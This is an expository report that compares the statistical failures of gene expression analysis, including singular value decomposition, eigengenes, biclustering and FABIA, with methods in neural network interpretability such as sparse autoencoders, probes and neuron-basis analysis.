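# What Neural Network Interpretability Can Learn from the Statistical Failures of Gene Expression Analysis

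## Gene expression tables, network activations and the search for components

Gene expression analysis measures how active an organism's genes are. Neural network interpretability studies the values that an artificial neural network computes between its input and its output, with the aim of explaining how the network produces its behaviour. Researchers in both fields collect their measurements in a large table of numbers and search it for patterns that might correspond to something real, such as a biological process in a cell or a concept that a language model uses.

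From the late 1990s, biologists could measure the expression of thousands of genes at once, and they published many patterns found in the resulting tables. Many of these patterns turned out to be artefacts. Some reflected the day on which a laboratory had processed its samples. Others arose because researchers tested so many genes that a few looked striking by chance, chose and tested a pattern on the same data, or compared it with too weak an alternative. Interpretability researchers now use similar tools to search tables of language model activations. Whether they risk the same mistakes, and which of the biologists' remedies would help them, depends largely on what the two kinds of table contain.

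### How a gene expression table comes about

Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes, but cells differ in which ones they use. To use a gene, a cell copies it into molecules of RNA, usually as a step towards making a protein. The amount of a gene's RNA in a piece of tissue is therefore a rough measure of how active the gene is there.

A microarray uses light to measure how much RNA a sample contains from each gene. It is a chip with a grid of spots, each holding many identical short strands of DNA that match one gene. Researchers extract the RNA from a sample, copy it into DNA that carries a fluorescent dye, and wash the mixture over the chip. The copies stick to the spots that match them, and a scanner records how brightly each spot glows. RNA sequencing, which has largely replaced microarrays, counts fragments instead. A machine reads millions of short fragments of the DNA copied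 from the RNA, and software matches each fragment to a gene. The measurement is the number of fragments per gene, adjusted for the total number read.

Either way, one run yields a value for every gene in one sample. Many runs together make an expression matrix, with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. Wall, Rechtsteiner and Rocha (2003), in *Singular value decomposition and principal component analysis*, described the usual proportions at the time: thousands or tens of thousands of genes, measured in fewer than ten samples in a typical experiment and in hundreds in the largest. Samples are few because each one adds the cost of another patient or animal, another chip and more laboratory work, while an extra gene needs only another spot on the chip. In a study of dividing yeast cells that Wall and colleagues use as an example, researchers measured roughly 6,200 genes at 17 time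 points, ten minutes apart. About 3,200 of those genes showed mostly random fluctuation. With so many genes and so few samples, many genes will rise and fall together by chance.

### Activations and neurons

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it uses weights learned in training to compute a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Some activations belong to neurons, units that add up their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear step. Others belong to the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes a neuron's activation as a function of the input text and the token's position, so a neuron has a separate value for each token. Collecting these values gives an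 activation matrix, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token.

Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, and that changing such a neuron affects the model's behaviour on each of them. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. An ideal neuron would be easy to interpret. In Barez and colleagues' hypothetical example, its activation would be large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing it would push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

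One proposed explanation is superposition. A feature is a variable that the network itself represents and uses. A layer with *d* neurons has at most *d* directions at right angles to each other. If the model needs many more features than that, it can store them along directions that overlap slightly, so that each neuron helps represent many features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

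### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie along directions that cut across neurons, a researcher has to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out its standard form. Write *x* for the list of activations at one token. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *z*, with one entry for each unit, or latent:

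z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent fires on a token when its entry in *z* is above zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is one latent's direction in activation space, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents fired. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a large body of text to make the following loss as small as possible:

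loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Without such a limit, an autoencoder with more latents than activations could reconstruct *x* by using a large share of its latents on every token, and people would learn little from them.

Researchers would like to penalise the number of latents that fire. As Barez and colleagues explain, that number changes only in jumps, so it has no useful slope for gradient-based training to follow. Penalising the sum of the activation sizes is a workable substitute, but it makes the learned activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent has a direction of length 1 and its correct activation on some token is 5. If the penalty weight λ is 2, the loss is (5 − z)² + 2z, which is smallest at z = 4, so training settles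 on a value one fifth too low.

Gao and colleagues avoid this with a top-k autoencoder, a design from Makhzani and Frey (2013). It keeps the *k* largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. In the small example, the latent would then take its correct value of 5. The researcher also chooses the number of active latents directly instead of trying out values of λ.

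Gao and colleagues used this method to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. The reconstruction was good but far from complete. When they put the reconstructed activations back into GPT-4, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power. They also point out that even a perfect reconstruction could reveal no structure, because an infinitely wide autoencoder could have a latent for every possible activation and use just one per token. Many papers still call latents "features", but the terms are worth distinguishing because a latent is at best an estimate of a feature.

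### Null hypotheses, p-values and confounders

Suppose a team measures the activity of one gene in ten cancer patients. Five of them later relapse, and those five had the highest activity. The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which here means that the gene's activity is unrelated to relapse. If the null hypothesis is true, all 252 ways of assigning five relapses to ten patients are equally likely, and only one of them matches the relapses with the five highest values. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For a test that looks only for higher activity in patients who relapse, it is 1/252, or about 0.004.

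People often mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) uses this mistake to show how easily scientists misread even simple statistics. The p-value cannot be that probability because its calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true. The calculation also applies to one gene chosen in advance. Among 10,000 genes unrelated to relapse, about 40 would show the same perfect split by chance.

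Even a real association can be misinterpreted. If the patients who relapsed were also older, and the gene becomes more active with age, age is a confounder, a third variable that influences both relapse and gene activity, making them correlate. Similarly, a classifier trained to recognise favourable film reviews from a model's activations may learn to detect length instead if the favourable reviews in the training set are longer.

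### The two tables side by side

A gene module is a group of genes whose activity rises and falls together. Its nearest counterpart in interpretability is a latent. A gene signature is a set of genes whose combined activity predicts an outcome or marks a process. Its nearest counterpart is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, like the one for film reviews. In this report, "component" means any pattern that a researcher extracts from either table. Few authors have compared the two fields directly, so the pairing below is an analogy based on the form of the data, not an established result.

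| | Expression matrix | Activation matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Genes | Neurons, or coordinates of the residual stream |
| Columns | Samples | Tokens |
| Entry | Activity of a gene in a sample | Value of a neuron at a token |
| Component | Gene module | Latent |
| Predictor | Gene signature | Probe |
| Usual shape | Far more rows than columns | Far more columns than rows |

Genes correspond only loosely to neurons. A gene is a physical thing that biologists can look up and study in other experiments, and nobody would think of replacing 20,000 genes with 20,000 arbitrary mixtures of them. Neurons are also natural units to some extent, because the nonlinear step acts on each one separately. But Barez and colleagues note that no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so a researcher could rotate its whole coordinate system without changing the computation.

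The extra columns in a table of network activations should make coincidences rarer, but this advantage shrinks when a sparse autoencoder replaces a few thousand rows with millions, or when the analysis needs labelled examples, which are much scarcer than raw text. To check whether their autoencoders had recovered familiar concepts, Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a small probe to every latent separately and recorded the best score. A biologist does much the same when screening a whole expression matrix for the gene that best separates two groups of patients.

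Other differences favour interpretability. Two microarray runs on the same tissue give slightly different readings, while a network with fixed weights returns the same activations for the same input, apart from hardware rounding. This nearly eliminates the measurement noise that took up so much of the biologists' effort. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of texts and the random starting point of whatever autoencoder or probe the researcher trains.

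Inputs are also close to unlimited, unlike tumour samples, because a researcher can download or generate another million sentences. Counting tokens exaggerates this advantage, though, because tokens within a passage share a topic and an author. Gao and colleagues fed their models passages of 64 tokens, so 40 billion tokens make about 625 million passages. Even a huge collection of text may contain only a handful of useful examples of a rare behaviour.

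Researchers can also set any activation in a network to any value and run the same input again, whereas biologists can switch off a gene in cultured cells or in mice, but not in the patients whose tumours they measured. The results still need careful interpretation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when researchers remove attention heads, which move information between tokens, later parts of the model partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input.

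Finally, researchers can build a network with the same architecture but random weights and analyse it the same way. Biologists can shuffle the labels on their samples, but they can't make a tissue with the same genes and none of the biology. Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), regard this combination of full access, free intervention and ready-made comparisons as an advantage over other sciences. The test they propose need not take much computation, because *B* random comparisons allow a p-value as low as 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

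### Calls for statistical standards

Several groups have asked interpretability researchers to make more use of statistics, from different starting points. Bordt and colleagues start from applied statistics. They argue that because many interpretability methods "literally perform statistical research on the dataset of neural network activations", anyone who proposes a method should be able to say which specific question its output answers.

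In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review by twelve statisticians, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) treat a linear probe as a regression whose performance is evidence for or against the null hypothesis that the activations and the property being probed are independent. They worry that many findings rest on a few examples or on qualitative judgement, which leaves room for cherry-picking, and they want corrections for multiple testing when researchers screen thousands of neurons. Researchers usually report the effect of an intervention as a single number, even if they watched the result as it came in or steered the experiment towards suspected failures. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper from a department of biostatistics, Asiaee (2026) gives a method for putting confidence intervals around that number that stay valid under both practices.

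The other two calls argue from neuroscience, and none of the five takes gene expression as its main model. Hu and colleagues draw on the distinction between information that a brain region contains and information that the brain uses. Experimenters can decode the category of an object a person sees from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper, by Méloux and colleagues, calls for interpretability claims to come with estimates of uncertainty and with null comparisons, which show what the same analysis returns when the claimed effect is absent. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Their larger worry is that several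 incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and better estimates of uncertainty would not by themselves decide between them.

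## Eigengenes and the limits of the largest patterns

Singular value decomposition (SVD) was one of the first tools biologists used to search expression matrices. This method from linear algebra rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. Interpretability researchers also use it on activations. The order depends only on size, and the largest pattern is often not the one a researcher is looking for.

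### How singular value decomposition works

Each pattern combines two lists of numbers. One is a profile across samples, such as "low in the first two, high in the last two". The other gives every gene a weight, which sets how strongly and in which direction the gene follows that profile. The method starts with the single pattern that comes closest to the whole table, measured by squared error. It subtracts that pattern, finds the closest pattern to the remainder, and repeats until nothing is left. For a table X, the result is

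X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v₁ is the first profile across samples, u₁ is its list of gene weights, and both have length 1. The singular value σ₁ is the size of the pattern. The profiles are at right angles to one another, and so are the lists of weights. The first pattern accounts for a share σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) of the table's sum of squares. If each gene's values average zero, this is its share of the variance, and the method is the same as principal component analysis (PCA). *Singular value decomposition for genome-wide expression data processing and modeling* (Alter, Brown and Botstein, 2000) called the profiles eigengenes because each one looks like the readings of an imaginary gene.

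Suppose a laboratory measures four genes in four samples. It processes two samples on Monday and two on Tuesday, when every reading comes out higher. One sample from each day comes from a patient with a disease that raises genes 1 and 2 and lowers genes 3 and 4. After subtracting each gene's average, the laboratory has this table:

| | Sample 1 (Monday, healthy) | Sample 2 (Monday, ill) | Sample 3 (Tuesday, healthy) | Sample 4 (Tuesday, ill) |
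|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes 1 and 2 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Genes 3 and 4 | −2 | −4 | 4 | 2 |

Every entry is the sum of a day effect of size 3 and a disease effect of size 1. SVD separates them perfectly. The day pattern has the profile (−1, −1, 1, 1), before scaling to length 1, and a singular value of 12. The disease pattern has the profile (−1, 1, −1, 1) and a singular value of 4. The day pattern therefore accounts for 12² / (12² + 4²) = 90% of the variance, and a biologist who keeps only the largest pattern loses the disease effect.

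If the day effect shrinks to the size of the disease effect, genes 1 and 2 have the values (−2, 0, 0, 2), and genes 3 and 4 have the values (0, −2, 2, 0). Both singular values are then 4, so the decomposition is no longer unique. Day and disease still describe the table exactly, but so do the two distinct rows themselves and any other rotation of the two profiles. A sparse method would select the two rows because each gene then follows only one profile, but each of those profiles mixes the day with the disease.

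Singular values in real data are rarely equal, but when two are close, a little noise can determine how their patterns mix. Climate scientists use the same method on maps of the atmosphere and oceans, and they sometimes see components of similar size swap order from one dataset to another.

### Eigengenes of dividing yeast

Alter and colleagues analysed published measurements of 5,981 yeast genes at 14 time points, half an hour apart. The original experimenters had synchronised the cells to go through one division cycle roughly in step. The first eigengene was flat over time and accounted for more than 90% of the table. Alter and colleagues inferred that it combined the genes' steady activity with constant experimental offsets, so they set its singular value to zero and rebuilt the table. They then removed a steady scale of variation in a similar way. In the remaining data, the two largest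 eigengenes accounted for about 20% each and followed a sine and a cosine with the 390-minute period of the cell cycle. In the original table, the three oscillating eigengenes had accounted for only about 3%, 1% and 0.5%.

The researchers removed the flat pattern because its shape was of no use for a question about change over time. Its size could have been a reason to keep it. *The fitness trade-off between growth and stress resistance determines the phenotypic landscape*, a later study of yeast strains, kept the gene weights of the first pattern and treated them as "the most influential cellular state". The two groups prepared their data differently, which may justify the different decisions, but the fact that a pattern comes first in the decomposition does not.

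Alter and colleagues also compared their result with 784 genes that the original experimenters had classified as regulated by the cell cycle. For 641 of these genes, the two wave-shaped eigengenes accounted for more than a quarter of the remaining variation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two eigengenes account for over 40% of the variation in the whole adjusted table, so an average gene would pass that threshold too. The earlier classification also drew partly on the same measurements.

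Their second dataset illustrates the rotation problem. It included yeast in which one of two regulator genes, CLN3 or CLB2, was overactive, and its three leading eigengenes were similar in size. Alter and colleagues treated the sizes as equal and rotated the eigengenes to make them easier to interpret. One rotated eigengene was high where CLN3 was overactive and low where CLB2 was, which fits the stages of cell division that these genes control. Other rotations would have fitted the table almost as well without showing this contrast so clearly.

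### Overlapping causes and module eigengenes

Real causes are often correlated, but the profiles SVD returns are always at right angles to each other. Suppose process A runs in samples 1, 2 and 3 of six, and process B runs in samples 2, 3 and 4. Ten genes follow A, with a reading of 1 when it runs and −1 when it doesn't, and ten other genes follow B in the same way. The two profiles have a correlation of 1/3, so SVD cannot return both. Its largest pattern is their average, (0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1), which accounts for two-thirds of the variance. The second pattern is half their difference, (1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0). The largest eigengene looks like one process driving all twenty genes, when there are actually two processes that drive ten genes each.

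Biologists who study co-expression networks use "eigengene" in a second sense that avoids this. They first sort genes into modules whose members rise and fall together. Langfelder and Horvath (2007), in *Eigengene networks for studying the relationships between co-expression modules*, then put the genes of one module on a common scale, apply SVD to that module alone, and keep the first profile as the module eigengene. In the example, the module eigengenes of the two groups of ten genes would be the profiles of A and B, and the correlation between them would be preserved.

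Langfelder and Horvath used such correlations to study how modules relate to one another. In data from human and chimpanzee brains, they found seven shared modules, each with 40 to 884 genes. The human module eigengenes fell into three clusters, which they linked to the caudate nucleus, the cerebellum and the cortex, and the same three clusters appeared in the chimpanzee data. Two of the modules behaved so similarly across brain regions that Langfelder and Horvath questioned whether they were distinct. They concluded that the modules were distinct because only one was rich in genes related to white matter.

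That decision needed information from outside the table. *Geometric Interpretation of Gene Coexpression Network Analysis* gives two explanations for a high correlation between module eigengenes: the pathways may interact, or the modules may be badly defined and should be merged. The usefulness of a module eigengene therefore depends on how well the genes were grouped.

### Waves from smooth data

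Population geneticists apply PCA to data on how common genetic variants are in different places, and can draw each principal component as a map. Earlier researchers interpreted waves and gradients on these maps as traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that these shapes can appear without any particular migration, as long as neighbouring populations resemble each other. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) introduced versions of PCA that model and correct for this local resemblance.

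The waves arise because the profiles depend only on how similar each pair of samples is. If similarity falls steadily with distance, a slow wave summarises it well because it gives neighbours similar values and distant samples different ones. Shifting the wave sideways gives another that fits about equally well, so the result is often a sine and a cosine of similar size, followed by faster and smaller waves.

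Neuroscientists face the same problem with measurements over time. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", which shows that PCA can return oscillating components from smooth, time-shifted signals that do not oscillate. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example that illustrates the mechanism. Suppose many brain cells respond with the same bell-shaped curve z(t), but each cell *i* responds early by a small time τᵢ. Its response is then roughly z(t) + τᵢz′(t), where z′ is the slope of the curve. The one real signal has become two components, and the second looks like one cycle of a wave because the slope is positive and then negative.

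A sine and a cosine over a single yeast cycle are therefore weak evidence of a cycle by themselves. Alter and colleagues' second dataset is more convincing because it covers about two divisions and two of its rotated eigengenes repeat every 66 minutes, whereas smoothness alone would favour slower waves. The third eigengene was one slow wave over almost the whole experiment, so it could be an artefact of smoothness.

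The same caution applies to plots of a neural network's weights during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed long random walks in many dimensions with independent steps. The principal components are cosine waves, and the largest accounts for 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance. A smooth arc in such a plot is therefore not evidence that the network went through distinct stages, although it may have.

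### What dominates a network's activations

Language models have a rough counterpart to the flat yeast eigengene. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a few activations can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They occur in a few fixed coordinates, often at the first token of a text, and hardly change with the content. Suppose 1,000 coordinates have values around 1, and one more reaches 1,000 on one token in a hundred. Averaged over tokens, the ordinary coordinates together contribute about 1,000 to the sum of squares and the extreme one contributes 10,000. The largest component then accounts for about 90% of the variance and shows little except which tokens have the extreme value.

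The network's huge activations resemble the offset in the yeast data only up to a point. An offset in a microarray reading has no function in the cell, but the network depends on its huge activations. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, the models' predictions collapsed. Replacing them with their average values did almost no damage, so the models seem to need a large constant there, not information about the text. A researcher studying how a model represents topics can leave these activations out, but an explanation of the whole computation has to include them.

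Token position can also dominate the leading components. GPT-2, for example, adds a learned list of numbers to each token according to its position, and the lists for neighbouring positions are similar. Near the input, the leading components can therefore rise and fall in waves along the text. These waves reflect a real position signal, but they are separate largely because PCA splits one smooth curve into several components. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the curve into latents that each fire on a short stretch of positions.

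### Structure of the data and structure of the model

Some interpretability researchers object more broadly that PCA, sparse autoencoders and any other method that breaks down one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find structure in the data that the model does not use. Suppose a network estimates house prices from age and size and uses each separately. If the older houses in the data are also smaller, the largest component of its activations may be "old and small", even though no part of the network uses that combination. Similarly, a tumour sample with more immune cells has higher readings for all the genes typical of those cells, so the genes form a strong component even if nothing inside a cell coordinates them.

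Sparsity does not remove the problem. Suppose later layers use a text's language (English or French) and tone (formal or casual) as independent variables. A sparse autoencoder can reduce the number of active latents from two to one by giving each of the four combinations, such as "formal French", its own latent. These latents mix the two variables, just as the sparse description of day and disease did. In other cases, separate latents for each variable are sparser. Either way, which description later layers use cannot be determined from the activations of a single layer.

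The computation can also create structure in the activations that doesn't affect the output. For example, a network might approximate x² with ten neurons and pass on only one weighted sum of their values. A decomposition will also describe variation in the ten values that leaves this sum unchanged.

Researchers can answer this objection most directly by intervening on the model. If they remove a component and the output stays the same, the model was probably not using it. In the x² example, they can also calculate how the output changes with each neuron, and this gradient points along the one direction that matters. Those who raise the objection accept such tests, but point out that a component close to a real feature would often pass. It may also be unclear what the output should be after the intervention.

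Other critics think an imperfect decomposition is still useful. People can learn something true about the information in a model from a latent for "formal French", even if the model handles language and tone separately. The reply is that raw neurons already contain this information with no reconstruction error, so a decomposition is useful only if it comes closer to the model's own computation. That seems right for explaining how a network works, but a less faithful decomposition could be enough to monitor it for certain topics. Supporters of the objection do not regard it as proof that these methods must fail. It does undermine the common use of accurate reconstruction as evidence for them, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations very accurately along directions that the network never uses.

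### Neurons as preferred axes

Choosing a rotation would be easier if the network already had meaningful axes. The obvious candidates are the neurons in its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks where a nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour.

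In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, and about 7% had two related jobs. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it used a different model and weaker tools.

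The 90% figure also depends on which weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. According to Cammarata, neurons often acquire apparently unrelated jobs in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Whether this neuron has one job or several is partly a matter of definition.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made more systematic measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, many neurons are grouped into experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Another model, given a written description of a neuron, could distinguish text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is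 an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues still found some polysemantic neurons.

This kind of sparsity is evidence that the neuron axes are special. After a random rotation, a layer's values would have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the strongest 7.8% would contain only about 38% of the total squared activation, so removing the rest would probably do much more damage. But the nonlinear step pushes many activations towards zero even before training, so sparse neurons need not correspond to concepts.

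Sparsity also looks different when researchers count neurons instead of calculating percentages. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 models needed to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also found that expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

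Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the model's computation as well as what makes them fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires on two topics that seem unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the Gospel of John, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result does not show how often one neuron contributes unrelated concepts at different times.

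Their readings also depend on the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's internal values into concepts by averaging over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report that some of these positions add a lot of noise to the average, and they describe an improved version of the lens.

The evidence is less clear for the residual stream, where in theory no operation singles out particular axes. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms that some coordinates are special in practice and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. An axis can therefore stand out because of how the network learned, without representing anything in particular.

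Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to follow a concept through the network. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though those neurons tended to represent related concepts. Similarly, biologists can look up each gene by name, but most biological processes involve many genes, and biologists still have to work out which ones belong together.

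## Biclustering and sparse components

The simplest way to find genes that belong together is to measure how similarly each pair behaves across all the samples and cluster the similar ones. But many biological processes run only in some tissues or under some conditions. Suppose two genes are perfectly correlated in the 10 of 100 samples where a process controls them, and vary independently in the other 90. If each gene has the same average and spread in both sets of samples, their correlation across all 100 is about 0.1. Roughly a third of unrelated gene pairs would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, by chance.

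In *A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques*, Padilha and Campello (2017) point out that ordinary clustering puts every gene in exactly one group, although a gene may take part in several processes or in none that the experiment captured.

A bicluster is a subset of genes that behave alike across a subset of samples. Biclusters can overlap, and they can leave genes and samples out. They also connect genes to traits. *Comparison of sparse biclustering algorithms for gene expression datasets* (Nicholls and Wallace, 2021) gives the example of a bicluster that contains a few genes and every patient with a certain disease, which makes those genes worth investigating. Language models could have similar structure, with neurons that work together on computer code but are mostly unrelated on other text.

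### Cheng and Church's score

Statisticians had a method for grouping rows and columns together by 1972, but it became popular in biology only after Yizong Cheng and George Church applied the idea to gene expression in 2000. They looked for blocks of the table in which every entry is roughly a gene's level plus a sample's level. Their score, the mean squared residue, measures how far a block departs from this pattern. *Configurable pattern-based evolutionary biclustering of gene expression data* gives the formula for a block with |I| rows and |J| columns:

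H = (1 / (|I| |J|)) Σ (bᵢⱼ − rᵢ − cⱼ + m)²

Here bᵢⱼ is an entry, rᵢ the average of its row, cⱼ the average of its column and m the average of the whole block. A block counts as a bicluster if its score is below a threshold δ.

The rows (1, 2, 4) and (3, 4, 6) score 0, because the second gene is always 2 higher than the first. If the 6 becomes a 9, the gaps between the rows are 2, 2 and 5, which average 3. The residues are then 0.5, 0.5 and −1 in the first row and −0.5, −0.5 and 1 in the second. The six squared residues add up to 3, so the score, which is their mean, is 0.5.

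Two rows of (5, 5, 5) also score 0. Many genes hardly change in a typical experiment, so a search for low scores can return large blocks of nearly constant rows. Cheng and Church used the variance of the rows to reject such blocks. The score can also penalize genes that rise and fall together. The rows (1, 2, 4) and (2, 4, 8) are perfectly correlated, but they score 0.39 because the second gene is a multiple of the first instead of a constant amount higher. Doubling every reading in a table also quadruples the scores, so a threshold that suits one dataset may be useless for another.

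There are too many possible blocks to check them all, since even 17 samples have 131,071 non-empty subsets, and each could be paired with any subset of several thousand genes. Cheng and Church therefore used a greedy search, which makes the best available change at each step. It removes the rows and columns that contribute most to the score until the block meets the threshold, then puts back any that fit.

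Early deletions can remove rows and columns that the search should keep. In one test, Padilha and Campello planted a block of 5s in a table of random values that were mostly between −2 and 2. The block alone would score 0, but the search starts with the whole table, where the rows and columns containing the 5s have some of the largest residues, so the algorithm deletes them early and misses the block.

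### Masking what has been found

The algorithm is deterministic, so a second search of the same table would return the same bicluster. According to *Identifying gene-specific subgroups*, Cheng and Church solved this by overwriting each bicluster with random values from the table's range before searching again.

Masking works well if biclusters are separate, but it damages any that overlap. Suppose two biclusters each have 50 genes and 50 samples, and they share 30 of each. Masking the first overwrites 900 of the second's 2,500 entries, or 36%. The largest intact rectangle has only 1,000 entries, so a later search may report a fragment of the real bicluster. The order in which the algorithm finds the two determines which one is damaged. Allowing overlap was one of the main reasons for biclustering, because genes can take part in several processes.

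### FABIA and the sparse autoencoder

A different approach is to estimate all the biclusters together. Hochreiter, Bodenhofer and colleagues (2010), in *FABIA*, introduced a method of this kind, whose name stands for "factor analysis for bicluster acquisition". It writes the expression matrix as

X = λ₁z₁ᵀ + λ₂z₂ᵀ + … + noise

Each λ lists gene loadings and each z lists sample factors, and most values in both are at or near zero. For example, the loadings (1, 2, 0) and the factors (0, 3, 5) produce a table with the rows (0, 3, 5), (0, 6, 10) and (0, 0, 0). The bicluster consists of the first two genes and the last two samples. The second gene's values are twice the first's, a pattern that Cheng and Church's score penalises but FABIA fits exactly.

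The equation resembles singular value decomposition, but FABIA also assumes that most loadings and factors are small. *FABIA* (Hochreiter, 2013), the software manual, explains that the method builds in this assumption by giving each factor value z a Laplace distribution before fitting the data. This distribution has a probability density proportional to e^(−√2|z|), with a sharper peak at zero than a bell curve and a higher chance of very large values. The negative logarithm of the density is √2|z| plus a constant, so making the values more probable means shrinking their absolute sizes. The penalty in a standard sparse autoencoder also shrinks the absolute sizes of its latents.

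The two methods can be matched term by term. The comparison rests on their equations, not on a published study of the two.

| | FABIA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern across rows | Gene loadings | Direction of a latent |
| Strength in each column | Sample factor, positive or negative | Latent's activation, never negative |
| Where sparsity applies | Genes and samples | Tokens |
| Number of components | About 20 in practice | Up to millions |
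| How strengths are computed | Statistical inference for each sample | A trained encoder |
| Treatment of error | A separate noise level for each gene | Equal weight for every coordinate |

A latent fires on few tokens, but its direction usually involves every coordinate. It therefore selects a subset of the columns (tokens), as a bicluster does, but not a subset of the rows (coordinates). This is reasonable in the residual stream, where a coordinate has no obvious meaning of its own, but it loses some information when the rows are neurons.

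The number of components matters more. *Rectified factor networks for biclustering of omics data* (2017) reported that FABIA is limited in practice to about 20 components because of the computation required. Interpretability researchers usually train overcomplete autoencoders, which have more latents than the layer has coordinates. When there are fewer components than coordinates and no component's direction is a mixture of the others, only one set of strengths can produce a given noise-free reading. In an overcomplete autoencoder, many sets can produce the same reading, and the pressure towards sparsity has to determine which one is used.

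The methods also calculate the strengths differently. FABIA estimates all of a sample's factors jointly, so once one factor accounts for a reading, the others don't have to. A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes each latent's value from a separate weighted sum of the activations. This is fast enough for billions of tokens, but two latents with similar directions may both activate when one would be enough.

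*Rectified factor networks for biclustering of omics data* came from the university in Linz where Hochreiter developed FABIA, and it brought biclustering even closer to sparse autoencoders. It used a neural network with many non-negative units and treated each unit as a bicluster, made up of the samples on which the unit was active and the genes whose weights activated it. *Outcome-guided spike-and-slab Lasso Biclustering* keeps the original form and still poses the problem as sparse factor analysis.

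### Tests with planted biclusters

Biclustering methods tend to do very well in the papers that introduce them. Hochreiter and colleagues planted known biclusters in 100 artificial tables, and their method, FABIA, beat all 11 competitors. Rectified factor networks later beat 13 methods, including FABIA, on 400 tables. *A GPU-accelerated algorithm for biclustering analysis and detection of condition-dependent coexpression network* reports that its method also beat 13 others. Such results are hard to compare because a method's inventors can plant the kind of pattern it finds best. Padilha and Campello left one widely used collection of test data out of their comparison, partly because its patterns came from a model that other researchers had designed to evaluate an early version of one of the competing methods.

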